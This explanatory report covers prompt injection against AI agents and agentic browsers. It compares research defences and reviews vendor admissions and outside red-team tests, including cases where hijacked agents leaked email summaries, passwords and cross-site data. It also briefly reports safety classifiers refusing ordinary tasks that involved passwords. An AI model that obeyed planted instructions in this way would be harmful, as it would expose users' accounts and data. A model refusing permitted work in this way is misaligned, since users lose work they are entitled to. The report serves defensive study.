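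In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which Google DeepMind helped develop. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how the models work together. The planning model sees the user's request but not untrusted content, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads emails and other untrusted material but has no tools and can only extract information for the program, such as the amount on a bill. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.

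For the electricity bill, the program might search for statements, extract each month's consumption, compare the months and write an answer. The spoofed email can't add a step that forwards the statements, because the model that reads the email can't change the program. It could still supply a false value, such as the wrong consumption figure or an attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels each extracted value, and the software checks the label before passing the value to a tool.

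This division works best when the planner knows the necessary steps in advance. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) points out that CaMeL has to plan all its actions before it starts and struggles with web tasks that depend on what the agent finds. The electricity-bill errand is partly such a task, because the agent may need to check peak prices if the statements show a jump in the afternoon, but needs to look at past payments if they show an unpaid balance.

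### How SPIDES tracks information on websites

SPIDES, released by researchers at Microsoft and two European research institutes, lets the agent change its plan as it goes. It requires website operators to put two labels on parts of their pages, one stating whether they vouch for the content and one listing who may read it. The user keeps a list of sites they trust to supply these labels, and SPIDES ignores labels from any other site.

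SPIDES initially hides untrusted or private text from the planner. The planner can ask a second model to work on the text without seeing it, or reveal it and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. The planner's context, meaning everything it has seen so far, starts out trusted and readable by everyone. When it reveals an item, the permitted readers shrink to those allowed for both the context and the item:

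new readers = old readers ∩ readers of the revealed item

If the item is untrusted, the whole context becomes untrusted and stays that way. Before each action, SPIDES can apply two tests. The trusted-action test checks whether anything untrusted could have influenced the action. The permitted-flow test checks whether the destination is allowed to read all the information involved. Clicks and form submissions on a trusted site must pass the trusted-action test, because the user may have an account there. Filling in a form without submitting it, or acting on an untrusted site, has to pass only one of the tests. SPIDES prompts the user to approve any action that fails.

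Suppose that both the utility and the user's webmail have labelled their pages, and the agent does the following:

1. It reveals the electricity bill, which only the user and the utility may read. The context is still trusted, but its permitted readers are now the user and the utility.
2. It reveals the spoofed email, which is untrusted and which only the user and the email provider may read. The context becomes untrusted, and the user is the only permitted reader left.
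3. It tries to press Send on a message containing the bill. Sending uses the user's account on a trusted site, so the trusted-action test applies. It fails, and SPIDES asks the user.

Reading the email triggers the restriction, whether or not the planner realises that the email is malicious. But SPIDES would then also ask before sending a harmless message.

These rules do little about overreach, because information-flow control can establish that a stranger didn't cause an action but not that the user wanted it. If the agent had read only the bill and then decided to switch the household to a cheaper tariff, nothing untrusted would have influenced it, so SPIDES would allow the switch without asking the user.

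### What SPIDES costs in completed tasks

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attack scenarios across 28 linked websites they had built. They assumed an extremely powerful attacker. In most scenarios, as soon as a model read the attacker's text, they replaced its next choices with harmful actions. The attack success rates therefore measure how often attacks get past the surrounding protections once a model has been fooled, not how often real models are fooled.

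The table shows the share of attack scenarios that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks completed, averaged over five repetitions. The totals are calculated from the results for each type of attack and task.

| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, SPIDES | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 0% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
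| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 0% | 58.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 0% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 0% | 88.9% | 82.2% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points for three models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES because Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes refused tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material from the main model. This gain doesn't mean that restrictions generally make agents more capable.

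SOPGuard did much worse on the same scenarios, with 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeding. Another design, UCM, hid untrusted text but didn't track information after the second model had extracted it. It stopped every attack that used planted instructions, but 43% to 63% of attacks that used false data succeeded. Only six scenarios used false data, so these percentages are imprecise, but they show that hiding a stranger's instructions isn't enough if the planner still acts on information the stranger supplied.

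The zero for SPIDES depends on two conditions that would be hard to meet in practice. Website operators would have to label their pages correctly, because private text marked as public would get no protection. The user would also have to judge every approval request correctly, and SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The tests used a simulated ideal user who always judged correctly, but a real user who approved the wrong request could let an attack through.

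SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42. That might be reasonable for a bank transfer, but it would add up for an agent that is free to use and works all day.

### Prismata's alternative to website labels

Prismata, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a web page's structure to work out which parts of the page to trust, so website operators don't need to label anything. Web pages consist of containers inside other containers, and a product review usually sits inside one that the site's developer has named something like "Reviews".

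For each button, link or form field, a model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model sees only the task, the item and the containers around it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. A separate process works inward from the outermost container, labeling each one before looking inside. Once it finds a sign such as "Reviews", it treats everything in that container as written by outsiders.

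Ordinary software then enforces the result. It removes outsiders' content that the task doesn't need, makes the rest read-only where necessary and blocks clicks on anything that isn't allowed. If the user has asked only why the electricity bill rose, Prismata should disable the button for changing tariff. Unlike SPIDES, it could also stop some overreach, but a model still has to judge correctly what the task requires.

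The method relies on attackers' text rarely appearing in the containers around a button. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of outsiders' content on real web pages and found that only 1.2% contained something the agent could click or fill in. Only 94 pieces, about 0.1%, contained such an element without an earlier sign that outsiders had written the content. These figures depend on the accuracy of the models used to identify the content.

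In tests on copies of shopping, forum and other sites, Prismata cut the average share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it, a loss of about one completed task in nine. During attacks, Prismata raised task completion from 4.5% to 23.0%, because the attacks no longer distracted the agent.

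The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, which failed most tasks even without Prismata, so Prismata could affect a more capable agent's task completion differently. All three main attacks used pop-ups and counted as successful if the agent interacted with one. In a separate test of attacks against websites' own features, one of 21 attempts succeeded without Prismata under one goal, and none did under another. Prismata stopped the attack that had succeeded, but a single case is weak evidence that it protects against this kind of attack.

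Prismata handles only text, so it doesn't protect an agent that works from screenshots. It also can't stop an attack that stays within the task. For example, if the user asks for the best-reviewed thermostat, the agent has to read reviews, and fake ones may lead it to buy a bad product.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) extends information-flow control to agents that see the whole screen. Its system, SA-CUA, starts with the screen hidden and reveals only regions it can identify as trusted. If the agent needs a value from a hidden region, the system uses trusted sources to work out what to expect and checks that the value matches. For example, it could compare a billing address found in an email with the user's approved contacts instead of asking the user to remember the address. In one test, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for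 a version of CaMeL adapted to computer use. No attacks succeeded against either.

### Use in consumer products

As of December 2026, no major consumer agent appears to use full information-flow control. Chrome's agent comes closest. Its User Alignment Critic, which Berschadski describes as partly inspired by CaMeL, is a separate model that reviews each proposed action and can veto it. The critic sees only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly.

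But Chrome's planner still reads untrusted pages and chooses its actions based on them, while CaMeL's planning model never reads them. The critic is also a model making a judgement about the user's goal, and if it wrongly approves an action, no label on the underlying information will stop that action. Agent Origin Sets and Safe Url also limit where information can go, but they work on sites and web addresses and don't track each value through the task.

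Adopting the research designs would involve more than adding another filter. SPIDES needs the utility, the email provider and any other site where it must recognise private information to label that information. Prismata doesn't need labels from sites, but it has to run a model over the structure of each unfamiliar page before the agent can use the page.

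## Why vendors say the protections can fail

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say publicly that attackers may get past the protections in AI agents. For the reasons they give, no one can guarantee that a model will always resist planted instructions, but guarantees about the software around the model may still be possible. The vendors ask users to reduce the remaining risk by being careful, and users may bear the loss when being careful isn't enough.

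### What the vendors admit

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted by Willison). On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In March 2026, it therefore recommended designing agents so that manipulation does limited harm even when it succeeds. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 5 June that the company had announced stronger protection for the small set of users who might need it. Offering a stricter mode suggests that OpenAI accepts more risk in the ordinary mode, presumably because the ordinary mode is more useful.

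As of November 2026, Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warned that "the risk is not zero" and that new attacks might emerge that its tests didn't cover. It reported that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in an internal test that combined attacks known to be effective. A second help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, has a similar warning and adds that Claude can make mistakes even when no one is attacking it, so it recommends human oversight when the stakes are high.

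Google gives the bluntest warning. In guidance for people building browser agents, published on 9 June 2026, it notes that some models include safety layers against prompt injection but says that it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself" (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that research on injection is still maturing and that agents shouldn't rely on detection alone.

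The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view. David C, one of its technical directors, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (8 December 2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. He advises them to be wary of any product that claims to stop it, and says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

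The vendors' admissions are credible partly because they are bad for sales. But they also benefit the vendors, because a company that has warned its users can more easily claim that those users accepted the risk.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what should come next. In the electricity-bill errand, that sequence includes the vendor's rules, the user's question and the spoofed email. The model has no separate channel for text that it must never obey. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that experts consider the risk of prompt injection "a feature not a bug".

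David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless website might insert a visitor's text directly into a database command, which lets an attacker type text that the database runs as part of the command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains.

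Language models don't strictly separate instructions from data. Chrome for Developers recommends "spotlighting", which means tagging untrusted text or converting it into a different encoding. It considers tags suitable for low-risk uses and encoding for high-risk ones, although encoding makes the text about a third longer. With either method, the developer must tell the model how to treat the marked text, so the protection depends on the model following that instruction.

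This argument shows that nothing in the model's design blocks a planted instruction, but not how often the model will follow one. A bank clerk also reads orders and information in the same way, yet can read a forged letter without obeying it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's test results show that training can make a model much better at resisting planted instructions.

Complete separation would also cause a problem for agents, because they need to follow some instructions from strangers, such as the steps on a shop's returns page. Databases don't have this problem because they never need to treat a customer's surname as a command.

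### Unpredictable responses to new text

Chrome for Developers bases its claim about guarantees on the fact that language models are probabilistic. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an email that fails to fool an agent once might fool it the next time.

The main obstacle, more than randomness, is that a vendor can't test every possible attack. Without randomness, a model would respond the same way every time it received the same text, but the vendor still wouldn't know how it would respond to text nobody had tried. As David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Testing a sample of them gives the vendor a failure rate rather than a guarantee.

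A low attack success rate may be good enough for an individual. Anthropic's figure of 0.08% is one success in 1,250 attempts, so someone who encounters a few such attacks a year has little to fear. But at that rate, an attacker who sends the same email to a million users would fool about 800 agents.

But neither calculation is reliable, because 0.08% is an upper limit on the average success rate across a collection of attacks. Most of them might never work while one works often, and an attacker would send that one.

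### Attackers who adapt

OpenAI expects attackers to keep changing their methods, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target. Willison (2025) reported that when Anthropic first piloted its browser agent in August 2025, attacks in the company's own tests succeeded 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases before it added safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without outside safeguards, on a test first developed for the pilot. Anthropic then replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, which succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5 without the safeguards. The rate rose because the attacks were stronger, so the earlier perfect score showed only that the model could resist the older attacks.

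With the latest safeguards on, none of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

Defenders can adapt too. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library it uses to train later models and safeguards, and OpenAI retrains its models against the attacks its automated attacker finds. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, but says using such a model isn't always feasible or cost-effective. This matters for agents offered for free, which have to be cheap to run.

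Because attackers adapt, a good security score can go out of date even if the product hasn't changed, though this doesn't mean attackers will always win. A later fix also can't get back bank statements that an agent has already sent.

### Hostile content almost anywhere

An agent may encounter planted instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and ordinary web pages. OpenAI calls this range "effectively unbounded". A vendor can't inspect them all in advance, and many change after inspection.

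Sticking to reputable sites only partly protects users, because those sites also publish text by strangers. Chrome for Developers gives the example of a user comment that reaches the agent through an otherwise trustworthy site. In the electricity-bill errand, the spoofed email also arrives through a reputable email service.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a planted instruction can also enter an agent's memory and influence its decisions long after the original source has gone. This is a particular concern for dots, which build up memories from connected apps. Search Engine Journal reported that, as of 30 September 2026, users couldn't view or edit individual memories. Disconnecting an app didn't erase what a dot had already saved from it, but resetting the dot did.

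Unlike the other reasons, this one depends partly on the user's choices. An agent that reads only twelve statements the user downloaded from the utility has far fewer places to encounter an attack than one that searches a whole inbox.

### Guarantees outside the model

All these arguments concern what a model might do after reading hostile text, so they don't rule out guarantees that hold whatever the model does. For example, the tools that dots use for proactive research can't directly send messages. Even if a planted email fooled a dot overnight, the dot couldn't use those tools to forward the electricity statements.

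But that guarantee is narrow. The dot could save a misleading note and rely on it the next day while using tools that can send messages. The user would then depend on the model and the usual checks again.

Some research designs, such as CaMeL, provide broader guarantees by controlling where information can go. David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails the user can't open the user's electricity statements or send messages from the user's account, so under this rule an agent that had read the stranger's email couldn't either. This would prevent the theft, but the agent also couldn't finish the errand if it still needed to open the statements.

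Such guarantees also depend on the software being written correctly and on a clear understanding of what it restricts. Cowork now runs tasks on Anthropic's servers, in temporary environments that can't reach the user's home network. But Anthropic warns that this isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" through connected apps.

Developers can also overstate how much of a protection is deterministic. Chrome for Developers lists user confirmation under deterministic guardrails, but software can guarantee only that the agent pauses before sending a message, not that the user will make the right decision. The same list includes telling the model to heed a warning label on untrusted content, which guarantees even less because the model may ignore the label.

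### How much several layers help

Vendors respond to these weaknesses with defence in depth. Suppose that a product has three layers and that each one misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

If the same attacks fool every layer, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. The true figure depends on how often each layer misses the attacks that the earlier layers have already missed. This table shows what could happen to 1,000 attacks:

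| How the failures are related | Past one layer | Past two layers | Past all three | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Partly shared | 100 | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| Completely shared | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

In the middle row, each layer misses 10% of all attacks when tested alone. But the second layer misses half of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses 80% of those that got past both. Together, the three layers let through 40 times as many attacks as independent layers would. Testing each layer separately couldn't distinguish these three cases, so a vendor has to test the layers together.

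Anthropic has published one such comparison. Its probes scan the material that Claude reads and warn the model when they detect a likely attack. On the newer, stronger test, 17.6% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without extra safeguards, and 16.7% succeeded with the best ones available in November 2025. The safeguards stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic's later safeguards did much better, reducing the rate for Opus 5 from 3.8% to zero.

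The protections' failures are likely to overlap. Anthropic uses the same library of attacks to train its models and its safeguards, so an attack unlike anything in the library could get past both. A probe's warning goes to the model under attack, which may respond wrongly. An email that looks like a genuine billing request may get past the classifier, the planner and the user for the same reason, and an adaptive attacker will look for attacks like this.

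Layers of protection are more likely to fail independently when they use different information or work in different ways, as a content classifier and a fixed list of approved recipients do.

The number of layers can also depend on the user's settings. In Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews actions for safety before they run, but it doesn't review connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks them as destructive. In "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing checks Claude's actions. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting files, but this protection doesn't apply when Claude operates the user's computer through the screen. An impressive result for the full set of protections may therefore not apply to someone using the product with some of them off.

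More layers can also mean more false alarms. If each of three layers independently blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they block about 3%.

### What the vendors ask of users

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar advice. Applied to the electricity-bill errand, it has these benefits and limits:

| Advice | How it helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Give narrow instructions | "Explain last month's bill, but don't contact anyone or change anything" makes a wrong action easier to recognise | A fooled planner may ignore the limits |
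| Stay logged out where possible | The agent can't use the utility account or the inbox | The user has to download the statements and supply them |
| Review confirmations carefully | The user may notice an unfamiliar recipient | The agent has to ask, and the user has to spot the problem |
| Avoid sensitive accounts | A separate browser profile keeps the agent away from the bank | An ordinary inbox may contain bank statements and medical letters |

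Staying logged out is the strongest protection because the agent can't access the user's accounts, whereas narrow requests still rely on the model to resist planted instructions. OpenAI warns against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because they make it easier for a planted instruction to influence the agent. Specific requests are safer, but OpenAI says they don't eliminate the risk.

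Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome on sites that contain other people's personal information, or to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. For Cowork, it suggests using a dedicated folder, backing up important files and manually approving actions that are hard to undo. It also advises against scheduling tasks that send messages or make purchases, because nobody may be watching when they run.

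This advice is sensible but conflicts with how Anthropic promotes the product. Its launch post presents Claude in Chrome as a way to use internal dashboards and vendor portals with the user's existing logins, and many of those hold sensitive company data. Its example of a prompt injection involves a user who has asked Claude to draft email replies. Almost every inbox contains other people's personal information, so a user who followed the help page strictly might not give Claude that task.

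### Whether users can judge the risk

Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) observed in January that Anthropic placed much of the responsibility for using Cowork securely on its users. Anthropic had told them to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Its current help page still gives this advice, and lists signs such as unexpected websites or a task that grows beyond the original request.

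Most people aren't equipped to do this. David C says that even experienced web developers don't understand injection well. An agent searching for electricity statements might have a good reason to open an unfamiliar site, and its user may not know whether the site belongs to the utility's payment company. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could act on a planted instruction before the user notices. Claude's side panel in Chrome approves actions automatically by default, so the user may have little reason to watch.

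Vendors reply that security is, in the Frontier Model Forum's words, a "shared responsibility". Developers train the models, the companies that deploy them restrict and monitor what they can do, and users decide what to use them for and which permissions to grant. The Forum argues that the possible damage grows with the access a user allows, and that users differ in skill and in willingness to take risks. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI similarly promises to leave important decisions to users.

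The reply is partly right, because only the user knows that a folder contains the family's passports, or how much inconvenience they would accept to protect it. But the Forum also says that security guidance should match what each party can directly control. Users can control access, but not how a planner responds to a disguised instruction, and they often can't see it happen. By the Forum's standard, vendors should do most of the work of detecting attacks and choose default settings that are safe for someone who never reads the help page.

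The Forum concedes that some approval systems may create an "illusion of oversight" because users click through them without thinking. If so, asking for approval may shift responsibility to the user without adding much protection. Willison raises a related problem with OpenAI's hope that people will eventually trust its agent as they would a competent colleague. He would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, but an AI system can't be held accountable in this way.

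### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Anthropic says in its help pages that users "remain responsible" for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases and scheduled tasks. With ChatGPT Wallet, the shop remains responsible for delivery, returns and customer service, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

Wallet users keep their card protections, which work best when a thief uses the card or a shop fails to deliver. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday and it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the agent to spend the money, and the airline supplied what the agent ordered. Wagman says no rule currently determines whether the user, the AI company, the merchant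 or the payment provider bears such a loss. She suggests assigning it in advance, perhaps to whichever party could have prevented the mistake most cheaply.

For now, the loss will often fall on the user. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published on 12 November 2026, explains that banks treat an agent like a person who has borrowed the cardholder's card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still considers the payment authorised. US federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but that doesn't help if the bank decides that the user authorised the agent. Kiplinger says American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents, with conditions.

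Consumer law may give the buyer another remedy. In the EU and the UK, people can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or their agent made the mistake. This would cover most wrongly ordered thermostats, although the buyer might have to pay return postage. It generally wouldn't cover flights or hotel bookings for specific dates. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so buyers there often depend on the shop's returns policy.

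Responsibility for a purchase caused by prompt injection is less clear. The user authorised the agent to shop but never wanted that item, and the attacker may be impossible to find.

Kiplinger recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. If the account has no overdraft or link to other savings, the balance caps the loss from an attack, a mistake or a careless approval.

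## What outside tests of agent products have found

Independent researchers have made all the major browser agents take harmful actions, but they have much less evidence of how often this happens. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial agent's model and safeguards, so most tests that report a rate use a model connected to the researcher's own software rather than the product people buy. Most of the research also covers browser agents, because OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse launched only in September 2026.

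### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested whether seven named products preserve the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 with the same access as any customer, using their own accounts and the latest stable version of each product on a Mac. They paid for a subscription where the free version was too limited.

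Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a set of web pages that each gave a different fact about a fictional person called Alice. One page stated that she likes cats, and it contained an embedded page from a second site stating that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two sites. They counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once. When an agent refused or failed, they tried at least three times in fresh chats.

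| Product | Read another site's content embedded in the page | Read a password shown as dots | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed what the page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
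| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet could therefore carry information across the boundary. The others were safer mainly because they could do less. Edge was a partial exception because Copilot freely read other open tabs, including those from different sites. Chrome, Claude and Brave needed the user's permission to do that.

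Reading across sites does no harm by itself. To steal data, an attacker also needs the agent to obey a hostile page and send the data out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, where one test site obtained the content of another site embedded in it. An embedded site also obtained the content of the page around it, as if an advertisement had copied the email displayed around it. Chrome, Claude and Comet did not follow the simple instructions the researchers planted, but this is weak evidence of safety because the researchers weren't trying to develop sophisticated attacks. They found that if an injection succeeds in any of these three products, the browser's separation between websites won't contain the damage.

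Chrome's result is consistent with Google's decision to start with a simplified version of Agent Origin Sets, which limit the sites an agent can use.

Some problems arose without a planted instruction. Atlas, Chrome and Comet combined facts from pages the user had visited earlier, and Comet correctly listed seven of Alice's animals from past conversations. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a phishing site could leave a false telephone number for the user's bank in this history. The agent might identify the site as fraudulent during the visit, then repeat the number weeks later without linking it to that site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw the agents mix information but didn't carry out this attack.

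The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. The University of Washington's news report says that Perplexity also declined it and that Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI's objection is fair as a criticism of the test's realism, since the researchers themselves call the injection they used on Atlas simplified, but it doesn't apply to the finding about site separation. Wang and colleagues also found that agentic browsers frequently violated the same-origin policy.

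Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, which found Microsoft's Edge to be one of the more restrictive products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their test pages and prompts, so other researchers can check that result.

Their paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The project's public FAQ only advises caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome because it can run its own code inside web pages. The stronger advice makes sense for someone whose browser is signed in to a bank, but it is based on what the agents could reach, and the study includes no estimate of how often users are harmed.

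### Inspecting the code

In January 2026, the security consultancy Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It demonstrated data theft and other failures in agentic browsers, and it also recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. The post is useful to engineers, but it doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so consumers can't tell from it which browser to avoid.

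Testers can learn more when they can read a product's code. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, found that all nine products it examined were vulnerable. Two were open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS 0.28.1 and Vibe 0.1.8. The other seven were Chrome extensions, including Sider 5.21.1, which has six million users, and HARPA AI 11.4.0, which has 400,000. The researchers showed that an attacker could retrieve a user's unpublished paper from a conference website and send deceptive emails in the user's name. An attacker could also obtain conversation histories and the keys to AI services.

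These attacks assume a strong attacker, who has already exploited a flaw in the browser to take over the process that displays a web page. Lee and colleagues found that flaws allowing this kind of takeover occurred in Chrome at least once every two months, on average, between January 2023 and December 2025. Browser makers fix them, so an ordinary user with an updated browser would rarely be exposed. The result is still a serious criticism of the nine designs, because browsers separate their processes so that one compromised page can't affect everything else.

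Lee and colleagues chose open-source browsers because closed ones are considerably harder to analyse. As a result, the most detailed public evidence covers products that relatively few people use, while researchers have mostly tested Chrome and Comet from the outside.

### Scams designed for people

Most outside tests plant instructions for the agent. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* also looks at older web attacks, including scams designed to trick people. It lists 20 attacks, and its researchers implemented 18. To check whether the attacks generalize, they tested 14 and reproduced them on four major models from several vendors. Ten threats from the ordinary web reappeared, often in a stronger form, once an untrusted page could influence the agent.

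Several protections work by detecting a stranger's instructions, which a scam may not contain. In the electricity-bill errand, a fraudulent copy of the utility's website might show only a sign-in form and an overdue balance. A classifier trained to find instructions aimed at an AI model could pass the page as clean, and paying the balance might look like part of the user's task. The agent would have to notice that it was on the wrong site.

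The researchers conclude that agentic browsers aren't ready for the current web and that vendors need to redesign them. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that these weaknesses aren't peculiar to one model, since they reproduced an attack on four. It doesn't establish how often the attack would succeed against a particular product with its own warnings and approval prompts in place.

*Harness Matters* (November 2026) likewise treats deceptive page design as one of the two main practical risks to web agents, alongside prompt injection. It also criticises earlier studies for findings that are often tied to specific agents. A harness is the software that connects a model to a browser, controls what the model sees and carries out its actions. Two products that use the same model can have different harnesses, so one may be safer than the other.

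### Demonstrations on five products

On 5 August 2026, Zenity, which sells security products, demonstrated attacks on Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot, Claude in Chrome and Atlas. The harms SC Media describes include stolen passwords, phishing emails sent from the user's account, deleted cloud servers and, on Comet, control of the whole computer. Google was the only vendor to fix every flaw Zenity reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, didn't consider them worth fixing or had seen them before. OpenAI also said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to browsing in the ChatGPT app, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*.

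A demonstration like this proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because the audience sees the attempts that worked and doesn't learn how many failed first. It is also a poor basis for ranking products. SC Media judged that Chrome was the only browser to do well, whereas Gulf News reported that the researchers said Atlas had the strongest protections. Zenity had focused mainly on Atlas, and a team that spends longer on one product will usually find more wrong with it.

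Zenity's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about its general warnings, but not to doubt the attacks it has shown to work. Google decided to fix all the flaws reported to it, which is good evidence that those findings were sound.

A fix for one flaw is also weak evidence that a product will resist the next. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity first demonstrated this class of attack on Comet in March 2026. Five months later, Zenity showed it working on five products, including Comet.

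In September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed a different way to take control of agents. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that a single malicious browser extension could hijack the AI features of five products: Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. According to Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), the hijacked Comet agent opened the victim's email, summarised the messages and sent the summary to an address Weizman chose. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and take screenshots.

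The victim has to install the extension first, and nobody had observed a real attack of this kind. But if the attack succeeds, the agent receives the attacker's order as if it came from the user. Training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't help much, because the order doesn't come from a web page. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request could also fail, because the attacker has supplied the request. Keeping the agent signed out of the email account would still protect that account.

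Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 143.0.7499.192, and Microsoft fixed its own in Edge 150.0.4078.48. Weizman received $20,500 in rewards for the five vulnerabilities. Vendors sometimes treat outside reports as valuable, but their replies to the University of Washington and Zenity show that they don't always agree on what counts as a flaw.

### A benchmark with 793 runs

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Nicholas Saban, of the AI-testing company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how often attacks work. He connected models to his own harness through the interfaces that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to developers, so his tests left out the protections in products such as Claude in Chrome.

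He built eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and wrote 24 tasks that each took 4 to 12 actions. He also wrote 56 attacks by hand, based partly on descriptions in earlier research. The attackers' goals included stealing data, getting the agent to take unauthorised actions and making it stop before finishing. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted goal.

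None of 140 attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 combined, though the true success rate on tasks and attacks like these could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban left out the runs on one banking task because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. Including them would give two successes in 158 runs.

The benchmark provides less evidence about newer models than its total of 793 runs suggests. Only 158 runs used Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Another 564 were single-step tests of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5% of the attacks in those tests succeeded, and all of the successful ones were attempts to make the agent stop early.

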